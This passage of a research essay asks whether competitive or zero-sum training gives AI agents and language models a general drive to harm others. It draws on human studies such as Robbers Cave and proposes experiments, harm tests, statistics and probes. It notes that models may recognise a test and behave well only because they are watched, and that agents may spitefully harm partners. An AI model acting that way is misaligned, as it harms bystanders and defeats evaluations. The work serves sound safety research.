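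These results don't conflict. Suppose one player commits eight fouls a season and is rude to other students twice, while another commits four fouls and is rude once. Both players behave much better away from the pitch, but the rougher player is still the ruder student. A survey at a single point in time can't show whether sport made that player rude or a rude person became a rough player.

In a 2005 study, Inger Endresen and Dan Olweus followed several hundred Norwegian boys for two years, starting at about ages 11 to 13. Boys who took part in *power sports* (boxing, wrestling, weightlifting and Asian martial arts) became more antisocial outside sport, including in ways that weren't violent. This is some of the better evidence that the effects of a sport spread beyond it, because Endresen and Olweus looked at change over time and found little sign that more antisocial boys had chosen these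 sports.

However, this effect may not be evidence about competition. A weightlifter doesn't hit his opponents and can't take anything from them by force. Endresen and Olweus attribute the effect partly to the sports themselves and partly to the "macho" attitudes the boys met while training. An agent trained by self-play isn't exposed to such attitudes, although a language model is exposed to them through its training text.

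Research on martial arts alone points in the opposite direction. Anna Harwood, Michal Lavidor and Yuri Rassovsky combined studies of children and young people in *Reducing Aggression with Martial Arts* (2017) and found that training was associated with lower aggression. Self-selection may again explain some of this, since children who dislike discipline probably drop out.

How a teacher presents fighting may determine whether training makes students more or less aggressive. In a small 1986 experiment, Michael Trulson gave some delinquent teenagers traditional taekwondo lessons that included the philosophy and emphasis on respect. Others learned a modern version that taught mainly fighting. The traditional group became less aggressive, and the modern group became more aggressive. The study was too small to settle much, but it resembles the idea behind inoculation prompting, in which a developer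 changes what a model learns from a rewarded act by changing the words around it.

### Robbers Cave

In 1954, the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a famous study of competition at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. They recruited 22 boys of about 11, all from similar families and with no record of behaviour problems, and split them into two groups. The groups spent the first week apart and named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles.

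The researchers, posing as camp staff, then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests. The winning group would get a trophy, and each of its members a pocketknife. The boys insulted each other, burned flags and raided each other's cabins. Bringing the groups together for films and meals didn't help, and the meals turned into food fights. Relations improved only after the researchers arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failure in the camp's water supply and a truck that wouldn't start.

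The hostility went beyond the contests. The boys raided cabins, which earned no points, and kept up the insults at meals. But they directed the hostility at the other group and stayed loyal to their own, so it spread to new settings but not to new people. It faded once the boys had reasons to cooperate, which is a hopeful sign for developers who plan to follow contests with cooperative training.

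The study can't show that the tournament caused all the hostility, because it had no comparison pair of groups living in the same camp without a tournament. The boys had also begun to resent the other group's use of "their" places before any contest started. Forming groups may have caused part of the hostility, but the laboratory game in which people gave to their own side without hurting the other suggests that group membership alone doesn't cause much.

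Later work in Sherif's archives raised a more serious problem. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist and writer Gina Perry describes a camp that Sherif ran in New York State in 1953, where the boys got to know each other before he divided them. When the staff stole clothes and wrecked a tent to provoke a conflict, the boys worked out that the adults were responsible and stayed friends. Sherif ended the study. Perry argues that the staff at Robbers Cave also did more to encourage hostility than the published account suggests.

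The boys at the failed camp also competed for prizes, but competition didn't turn them against people they already liked. A tournament alone therefore doesn't explain the hostility at Robbers Cave.

### How much spreads, and to whom

People seem mostly to keep competitive aggression within the competition, though a little carries over. Athletes behave worst towards opponents, and in the largest set of experiments competition barely affected moral behaviour. The clearest evidence of harm to outsiders comes from the hot sauce experiments, which measured behaviour within minutes of a game. The findings that might reflect lasting change come mostly from studies that couldn't randomly assign people to compete.

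Hostility also spread in two different ways in these studies. At Robbers Cave, the boys stayed hostile to their rivals outside the games, while in the hot sauce experiments the hostility extended to a stranger. An agent that attacks its former duelling opponent in the warehouse may have learned something like the boys' hostility toward their rivals, and it might leave a new partner alone. A test for a general drive to harm therefore needs partners the agent has never faced as opponents.

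### What people bring to a contest

Twelve minutes of racing can bring out aggression that a person was already prone to, but it is unlikely to create new motives. A network that starts from random weights has no such tendencies to bring out, so the evidence that competing makes people more aggressive afterward is less worrying for game-playing agents than it first appears.

The evidence of bracketing is less reassuring for the same reason. People learn from parents, referees and the law which behaviour is acceptable only in a game, and they face punishment elsewhere for acts that would only earn a free kick on the pitch. An agent trained entirely in duels has no experience of other settings. It might not attack its warehouse partner, but it has no learned reason to hold back either. Language models fall somewhere in between, since they are trained on text about both sportsmanship and revenge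 before any competitive training.

Another difference is how long the effects last. If arousal explains the hot sauce results, the effect wears off as the player's pulse slows. A network's weights stay the same until it is trained further, so an effect of training would not fade in this way.

Evolution may be a better parallel to training than a single match, because it shaped human motives over a very long time by favouring whoever left more descendants. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that general spite is nonetheless rare in people. Human spite usually has a trigger, and its more common forms are vengefulness and a willingness to do serious harm to outsiders, which seems to have contributed to genocides.

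Even so, triggered aggression can persist when it no longer serves its purpose, as revenge seems to persist when it no longer serves as a deterrent. The Center quotes a review of research on revenge, which found that people deciding how severely to punish care more about matching the original offence than about deterring the next one. They often say their reason is deterrence, but they may come up with this justification afterwards.

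General spite may be rare in people only because it seldom benefited our ancestors, not because competition naturally produces narrow, conditional motives. If so, its rarity is little reassurance about AI systems, which can be trained under different conditions. Our ancestors could get hurt in any fight, their victims had relatives who might retaliate, and in a large population most of the benefit of harming one rival goes to everyone else. In a two-player zero-sum game, the attacker gets the whole benefit, and a simulated body that loses a fight starts the next one uninjured.

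## Experiments that could tell a general harm drive from a learned way of winning

Researchers can train copies of one AI network under different rewards, then put each copy in a setting where hurting a partner earns nothing. This kind of comparison was impossible at Robbers Cave, where the same boys could not live through the same summer both with and without a tournament. Most parts of the AI experiment already exist in separate studies.

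### One arena, five rewards

Suppose four agents collect crates in an arena and can strike each other. A strike destroys 3 of the victim's crates and takes time in which the attacker could have collected half a crate. Five groups of agents train in this arena.

| Group | Reward | Effect of one strike on the attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Own crates minus the rivals' average | +0.5 |
| Own score | Own crates | −0.5 |
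| Shared | Average of all four agents' crates | −0.875 |
| Ranking, strikes work | Prizes of 3, 2, 1 and 0 | Raises it if the attacker gains a place |
| Ranking, strikes do nothing | The same prizes | Can only lower it |

The lead group is the zero-sum group because its rewards always add up to zero. Own-score agents may sometimes strike rivals too, perhaps because a slower rival leaves more crates for them. If the lead group later harms partners more than the own-score group does, the extra harm probably comes from having been rewarded for rivals' losses rather than from ordinary selfishness.

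The two ranking groups compete for the same prizes, but in one of them strikes have no effect. If both groups later harm their partners, rivalry alone seems to be enough to cause the harm. If only the group with working strikes does, the more likely cause is practice at hurting rivals for reward.

Researchers also need to deliberately train some agents to have a harm drive, by rewarding them for harming partners in many different rooms and games. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions the similar idea of designing training environments that should produce a particular motive, then checking whether the trained systems generalise as predicted. If the tests can't pick out the agents trained to harm, finding no harm in the other groups is only weak evidence that those groups lack the drive.

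The groups will differ in skill as well as in their inclination to harm. Agents whose strikes did nothing in training will be bad at fighting, so they may do less harm simply because they lack skill. Every group should learn the same basic skills first, and the tests should use a lever that any agent can pull. If a test requires skill, researchers should count attempts separately from successes, as *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* does for its zaps.

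### Six tests after training

Training stops before the tests, so the agents receive no reward during them. If the agents kept learning, a habit could disappear before anyone measured it.

Four of the tests take place in a warehouse, where pulling a lever destroys 3 of another agent's crates. The agent loses nothing by pulling it in the free-harm test, and loses 1 crate in the costly-harm, bystander and helpless-partner tests. In the bystander test, the victim is an agent it has never competed with. In the helpless-partner test, the partner has no lever and will never meet the agent again, so the agent can't be acting in self-defence or trying to deter later attacks.

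It matters that the partner cannot retaliate, because the threat of punishment can hide what agents would otherwise do. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams and tested it in a game where players can keep tokens or contribute them to a common pool. When players could punish each other, they contributed 94 to 97 per cent of their tokens throughout training. Without punishment, contributions fell from 81 per cent at training step 100 to 31 per cent at step 150.

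The other two tests separate how the contest looks from its payoffs. In one, the agent returns to the old arena, but it and its partner now share a single score. In the other, the agent runs a market stall and is still rewarded under the old rule, its own sales minus its rivals' average, so spoiling a rival's stock is again worthwhile. A language model can read the new rules. A network trained from scratch needs a signal, such as a lamp whose colour indicated the scoring rule during its basic training. It also needs to know what the lever does, which it could learn on shelves that belong to nobody.

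The warehouse tests should run in two versions, one in a room that looks like the arena and one in a room that doesn't. The four explanations then predict different results.

| Test | General harm drive | Context-bound strategy | Plain selfishness | Failure to notice the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free harm | Harms | Doesn't harm | Indifferent, so may harm by accident | Harms if the room looks like the arena |
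| Costly harm | Harms if the price is low enough | Doesn't harm | Harms only to prevent an attack | Harms if the room looks like the arena, at any price |
| Bystander | Harms if the price is low enough | Doesn't harm | Doesn't harm | Harms if the bystander looks like an opponent |
| Helpless partner | Harms if the price is low enough | Doesn't harm | Doesn't harm | Harms if the room looks like the arena |
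| Old arena, shared score | Harms only if *w* is below −1 | Doesn't harm | Doesn't harm | Harms |
| New setting, old payoffs | Harms | Doesn't harm | Harms, because it pays | Doesn't harm |

As in Hanabi, a shared score hides all except the most extreme spite, but this test is good at finding agents that haven't noticed the new rules.

An agent that fights only in the contest it was trained on harms nobody in any of the six tests, but neither does an agent that has stopped working. Researchers should therefore also rerun the original contest to check that every group that learned to fight there still does.

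Real agents may not fit neatly into any one column. For example, an agent might harm only former opponents, like the Rattlers and the Eagles. Comparing the costly-harm test with the bystander test would reveal this if the partner in the costly-harm test is a former opponent.

### Estimating *w* from choices

Experimenters can narrow down an agent's social weight *w* by repeating the earlier choice between 3 points each and 2 points for itself with none for the other, while varying the 2 points. As before, an agent that takes the 2 points has a *w* below −1/3. If it then prefers 3 points each to 1 point for itself and none for the other, 3 + 3*w* is more than 1, so *w* is between −2/3 and −1/3. Offering it 1.5 points and none for the other halves this range, because an agent takes that option over 3 points each only if *w* is below −1/2.

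Real agents don't choose so consistently. A common way to allow for this is to suppose that the agent takes the harmful option with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × *D*)),

where *D* is how much more the agent values the harmful option than the equal one, and *β* measures how consistently it follows its preferences. Suppose an agent takes the harmful option 73 per cent of the time when it gets 2 points from it and 27 per cent of the time when it gets 1. These rates correspond to *β* × *D* of about 1 and −1. Since *D* is −1 − 3*w* in one case and −2 − 3*w* in the other, *β* is 2 and *w* is −0.5.

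Varying how much an agent must give up to harm an opponent also helps to separate spite from carelessness. A selfish agent that chooses at random one time in five will take the harmful option 10 per cent of the time, however much it must give up. An agent that wants to harm should do so less often as the sacrifice grows. Language models sometimes harm others with little regard to the circumstances. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents that punished others antisocially did so by reflex, picking out the most conspicuous contributor at the start of the game. How much punishment agents received in one round was almost unrelated to how much they gave in the next.

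Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, offer a more complete way to separate preferences from mistakes. They jointly estimate how much a model values its own payoff, others' payoffs, equality and the environment, and how often it chooses at random, repeats its last action or looks only one step ahead. With this method, an agent that exploits a partner because it can't foresee the consequences isn't automatically classed as selfish or spiteful.

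They also found that preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how the same language models behaved in three group dilemmas, though estimates from one dilemma did help to predict behaviour in the others. A study of harm should therefore estimate *w* both from simple choices and from a game with several rounds. If the two estimates disagree, an apparent drive to harm may be specific to one kind of test.

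### Checking the measure

Researchers can check a method for estimating *w* on agents whose reward included a known weight. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents on

own reward × cos *θ* + others' average reward × sin *θ*,

with a different angle *θ* for different agents. Dividing by cos *θ* gives own reward + tan *θ* × others' average reward, so tan *θ* is the social weight. Some agents had an angle of −15 degrees, which gives *w* = −0.27. With one partner, such an agent should give up 3 points each for 2.5 points and none for the partner, but not for 2 points and none. If it chooses differently, the measure may be faulty. But the agent may also not value what its reward encouraged, a possibility that the shaping account leaves open.

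A dislike of inequality can look like spite. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) describes two experiments in which animals could take away a partner's food. Chimpanzees mostly did so after the partner had stolen from them, while capuchin monkeys did so whenever the partner had more, regardless of how the partner got it. The paper treats the chimpanzees' behavior as punishment and the capuchins' as spite, but the capuchins may have disliked only that the partner had more.

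Two choices would help to tell these motives apart. In each, the agent can give up 0.2 points to take 1 point from its partner, which it should do if *w* is below −0.2. In the first, the agent starts with 3 points and the partner with 5, and harm brings them to 2.8 and 4. In the second, they start with 3 and 1, and harm brings them to 2.8 and 0. A spiteful agent would do harm in both, but an agent that dislikes inequality might do it only in the first, because harm narrows the gap there and widens it in the second.

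Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave language models a standard test of how much people value others' payoffs, and found that the models' answers shifted with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. A study of harm should therefore present every choice in both orders and several wordings. It should also check that the model understands the game. On comprehension questions taken from an experiment with people, five of the eight models succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time, but the other three succeeded less than 23 per cent of the time.

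The software that reads a model's answers can also distort the results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* warns of cases where a program records an answer it can't read as a zero. In a test of harm, a model that had started to write nonsense would then appear peaceful. Competitive training can make a model write nonsense, and the hidden-role study by He and colleagues found that some turns became unusable.

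### How many agents a study needs

Suppose agents trained for their own score pull the lever 5 per cent of the time, and agents trained on their lead pull it 10 per cent of the time. The number of independent choices needed from each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p* is their average. This gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Here, *n* is 1.086/0.0025, or about 435. If the lead group pulled the lever 20 per cent of the time, 76 choices from each group would be enough.

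The word "independent" matters more than the number. A network that happened to become aggressive during training will pull the lever again and again, and a thousand choices by that network are evidence about one training run. If each run provides *m* choices, and choices from the same run have a correlation of *r*, those choices are worth only

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.05, 100 choices from one run are worth about 17, so each group needs 26 training runs to reach 435. With 1,000 choices per run, it still needs 23. Once there are a few hundred choices per run, the only way to learn much more is to train more networks.

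Several existing studies have too few training runs for this purpose. In *You Only Align Once*, each of two populations had 100 agents, but all the agents in a population shared the same weights. Zarov and colleagues repeated each test 30 times at each stage of training, but all the stages came from one model. Their results are reliable evidence of how that model changed, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if someone trained it again. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* is better in this respect because it repeated its training with 10 random seeds.

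Five groups of 26 runs require training 130 networks. That is affordable for small game-playing agents but very expensive for large language models, so studies of language models will probably use fewer runs and detect only large effects.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models' training data includes descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and of experiments like the hot sauce one. A model that detects a test of spite may behave well because it is being tested. Another may compete more aggressively because the prompt contains the word "game".

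Experimenters often hide a study's purpose from human participants, but Saponara and colleagues point out that doing so with a language model can cause a problem, because the model has to guess the missing context and may guess differently in each condition. One alternative is to put the choice of whether to harm inside ordinary work. For example, a model that schedules deliveries might be able to delay another team's order by making its own slightly late. If it harms the other team there but not in an obvious laboratory game, it probably recognised the game.

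The model's written reasoning can also help show when a change in behaviour has nothing to do with ill will. Zarov and colleagues tested their model in a *stag hunt*, where each of eight players can take a small certain payoff or try for a larger one that requires at least six players. During training, the share trying for the larger payoff fell from 98 to 56 per cent. The reasoning did not become more self-interested, but the model wrote more often about the safety of the certain payoff. The shift seems to reflect less confidence in the other players rather than less concern for them. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of why a model acts, so it works better as a supplement to the choices than as a substitute.

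### Varied opponents

The opponents an agent trains against could change the result as much as the reward does. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, training against a varied group of opponents produced cooperation, but not when the agents were told which opponent they were facing. Variety apparently helped because the agents had to work out whom they were playing.

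The effect of varied training partners depends on the game. Madhushani and colleagues trained a selfish agent against partners with different social weights. In games like Chicken and the stag hunt, the agent learned to adjust its play to its partner. In games with only one sensible way to play, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned a single policy for every partner.

An agent that has learned to treat different partners differently is probably less likely to attack a peaceful stranger by mistake. But in the invented model of the duellist, a variety of contests made harm spread further. A good study would therefore train each reward group in two versions, one against copies of itself and one against a varied population. This doubles the number of networks, so a first study might do it only for the lead and own-score groups.

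### Testing with strangers: Melting Pot

Many multi-agent studies test agents only with the partners they trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes Melting Pot, a set of more than 80 tests that place agents with bots they have never met. Developers can train agents in any of 21 small video game worlds. The researchers then test the agents in the same world, where they can't learn from the encounter.

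In some tests, one or a few trained agents join a larger group of bots, and in others the trained agents are the majority. The first kind resembles the warehouse, since the agent joins unfamiliar bots that already have their own way of doing things. A third kind fills the world with copies of a single trained agent to show what happens when every agent behaves the same way.

Leibo and colleagues mainly score how well the trained agents do, but they also measure how well the bots they play with do, as a possible sign of how the agents might affect people. This second score is close to a measure of harm. On average, the bots did better with agents trained on the group's average reward than with agents trained on their own reward. The exceptions were worlds based on cooking and chemistry, where the agents trained on the group's reward hadn't learned the task and were no use as partners. A bot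 can therefore score low because its partner is incompetent.

These experiments could include a group of agents trained to maximize their lead over the other players. Melting Pot lets developers use the other players' rewards during training, so they could subtract the others' average from each agent's own reward. If bots did worse with these agents than with agents trained only on their own reward, attacks might not be the cause, because an agent that eats too many apples also lowers everyone's score. Melting Pot records events such as one player zapping another, so researchers could count the attacks.

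Leibo and colleagues left purely competitive worlds out when they measured the bots' scores, because a trained agent that does well in those worlds hurts the bots by definition. A study of harm should leave them out for the same reason and use worlds where agents can do well without hurting anyone.

One world in a later version of Melting Pot, which Madhushani and colleagues used, already lets players harm others at a loss to themselves. Five players eat mushrooms, and a red one gives the eater 1 point. Eating an orange one loses the player 0.1 points, freezes it for 15 steps and destroys each red mushroom with a probability of 25 per cent. If there are eight red mushrooms, it destroys two on average. If the other players would have eaten both, eating the orange mushroom is worth −0.1 − 2*w*, ignoring the delay, where *w* is the weight the player puts on others' points. This is positive if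 *w* is below −0.05. A selfish agent should learn to avoid orange mushrooms, so an agent that keeps eating them when others are nearby, but not when it is alone, is a good candidate for spite.

Melting Pot can't provide the new-setting test, because agents trained in one of its worlds generally can't act in another, where the controls and the view may differ. Some of its worlds share the same look and controls but differ in their payoffs, which are those of Chicken, the stag hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Moving an agent between these would mostly test whether it notices a payoff change that it can't see on the screen.

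### Looking inside the network

The tests so far rely on what agents do. Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict how much a partner is about to lose, the network probably represents that loss in some form, which a general harm drive in the full sense would require.

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) used a similar method to predict where other agents were heading. Its results also show that a probe's accuracy can be misleading. The probe predicted one agent's destination perfectly, but it could do this by guessing the usual landmark, because that agent went there 99 per cent of the time.

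This problem is more serious in a duel, because the opponent's payoff is always the agent's own payoff with the sign reversed, so a probe can predict it perfectly from the agent's own payoff. Researchers therefore need data from situations where the two payoffs vary independently, such as a warehouse where the partner's crates can fall while the agent's own pile grows.

In those situations, the probe may find nothing, because tracking the opponent's payoff separately never helped the network in a duel. If the probe finds nothing and the agent still attacks its warehouse partner, the most likely explanation is a habit triggered by familiar cues. Tracking each rival is more useful for the lead group in the four-player arena, and tracking a partner's losses is useful for agents trained on a shared score. Probes should therefore succeed on at least some of these groups. If they fail on all of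 them, the method may be at fault.

Probes can also mislead because a powerful one could learn to calculate the partner's loss itself from raw information about the scene. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which looked for plans inside an agent that pushes boxes, used probes with only 160 and 1,440 parameters and ran a comparison to check for this problem. A study of harm could train the same probe on the picture the agent sees. If the probe does as well there as on the network's activity, its success reveals little about the network.

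A kind agent needs to represent its partner's loss to avoid causing harm, so finding that representation wouldn't reveal what an agent wants. Researchers could test how the agent uses it by artificially raising the network's estimate of how much its partner will lose if the agent pulls the lever. An agent with a harm drive should then pull the lever more often, a kind agent less often and a selfish agent about as often as before.

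### What researchers have already done

The closest existing work covers different parts of the design.

| Part of the design | Existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One game, several rewards | Tampuu and colleagues' Pong agents | Tests under a reward other than the training one |
| Unfamiliar partners | Leibo and colleagues | Agents trained on their lead over others |
| A new game without further training | *You Only Align Once* | Competitive training |
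| Conduct outside the game after competitive training | He and colleagues | A measure of harm, and a group trained for its own score |
| Estimating *w* while allowing for mistakes | Abels and colleagues | Models trained in contests |
| Probes | *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* | Other agents' payoffs |

Zarov and colleagues came closest to testing for harm in a game the model hadn't trained on. Their model learned to work in teams across 147 training environments, with one reward for the whole team. In the test, eight agents in two teams could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, put them in a pool for all eight or spend them against the other team. The agents spent 56 per cent of their tokens against the other team at step 50 of training, about 2 per cent by steps 150 to 165, and 10 to 12 per cent by the end. They kept the freed tokens or gave them to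 their own team, and never put more than 1 per cent in the pool for all eight.

Hostility to outsiders therefore fell sharply during training on a shared reward, but the model did not become generous towards them. Zarov and colleagues had no group trained to compete, so they can't say whether competition would have kept hostility high. Early in training, the model spent 56 per cent of its tokens on hurting the other team, although it was never rewarded for beating anyone. A researcher who trained a similar model in contests and tested it only once could easily blame the contests for hostility that was there from the start.
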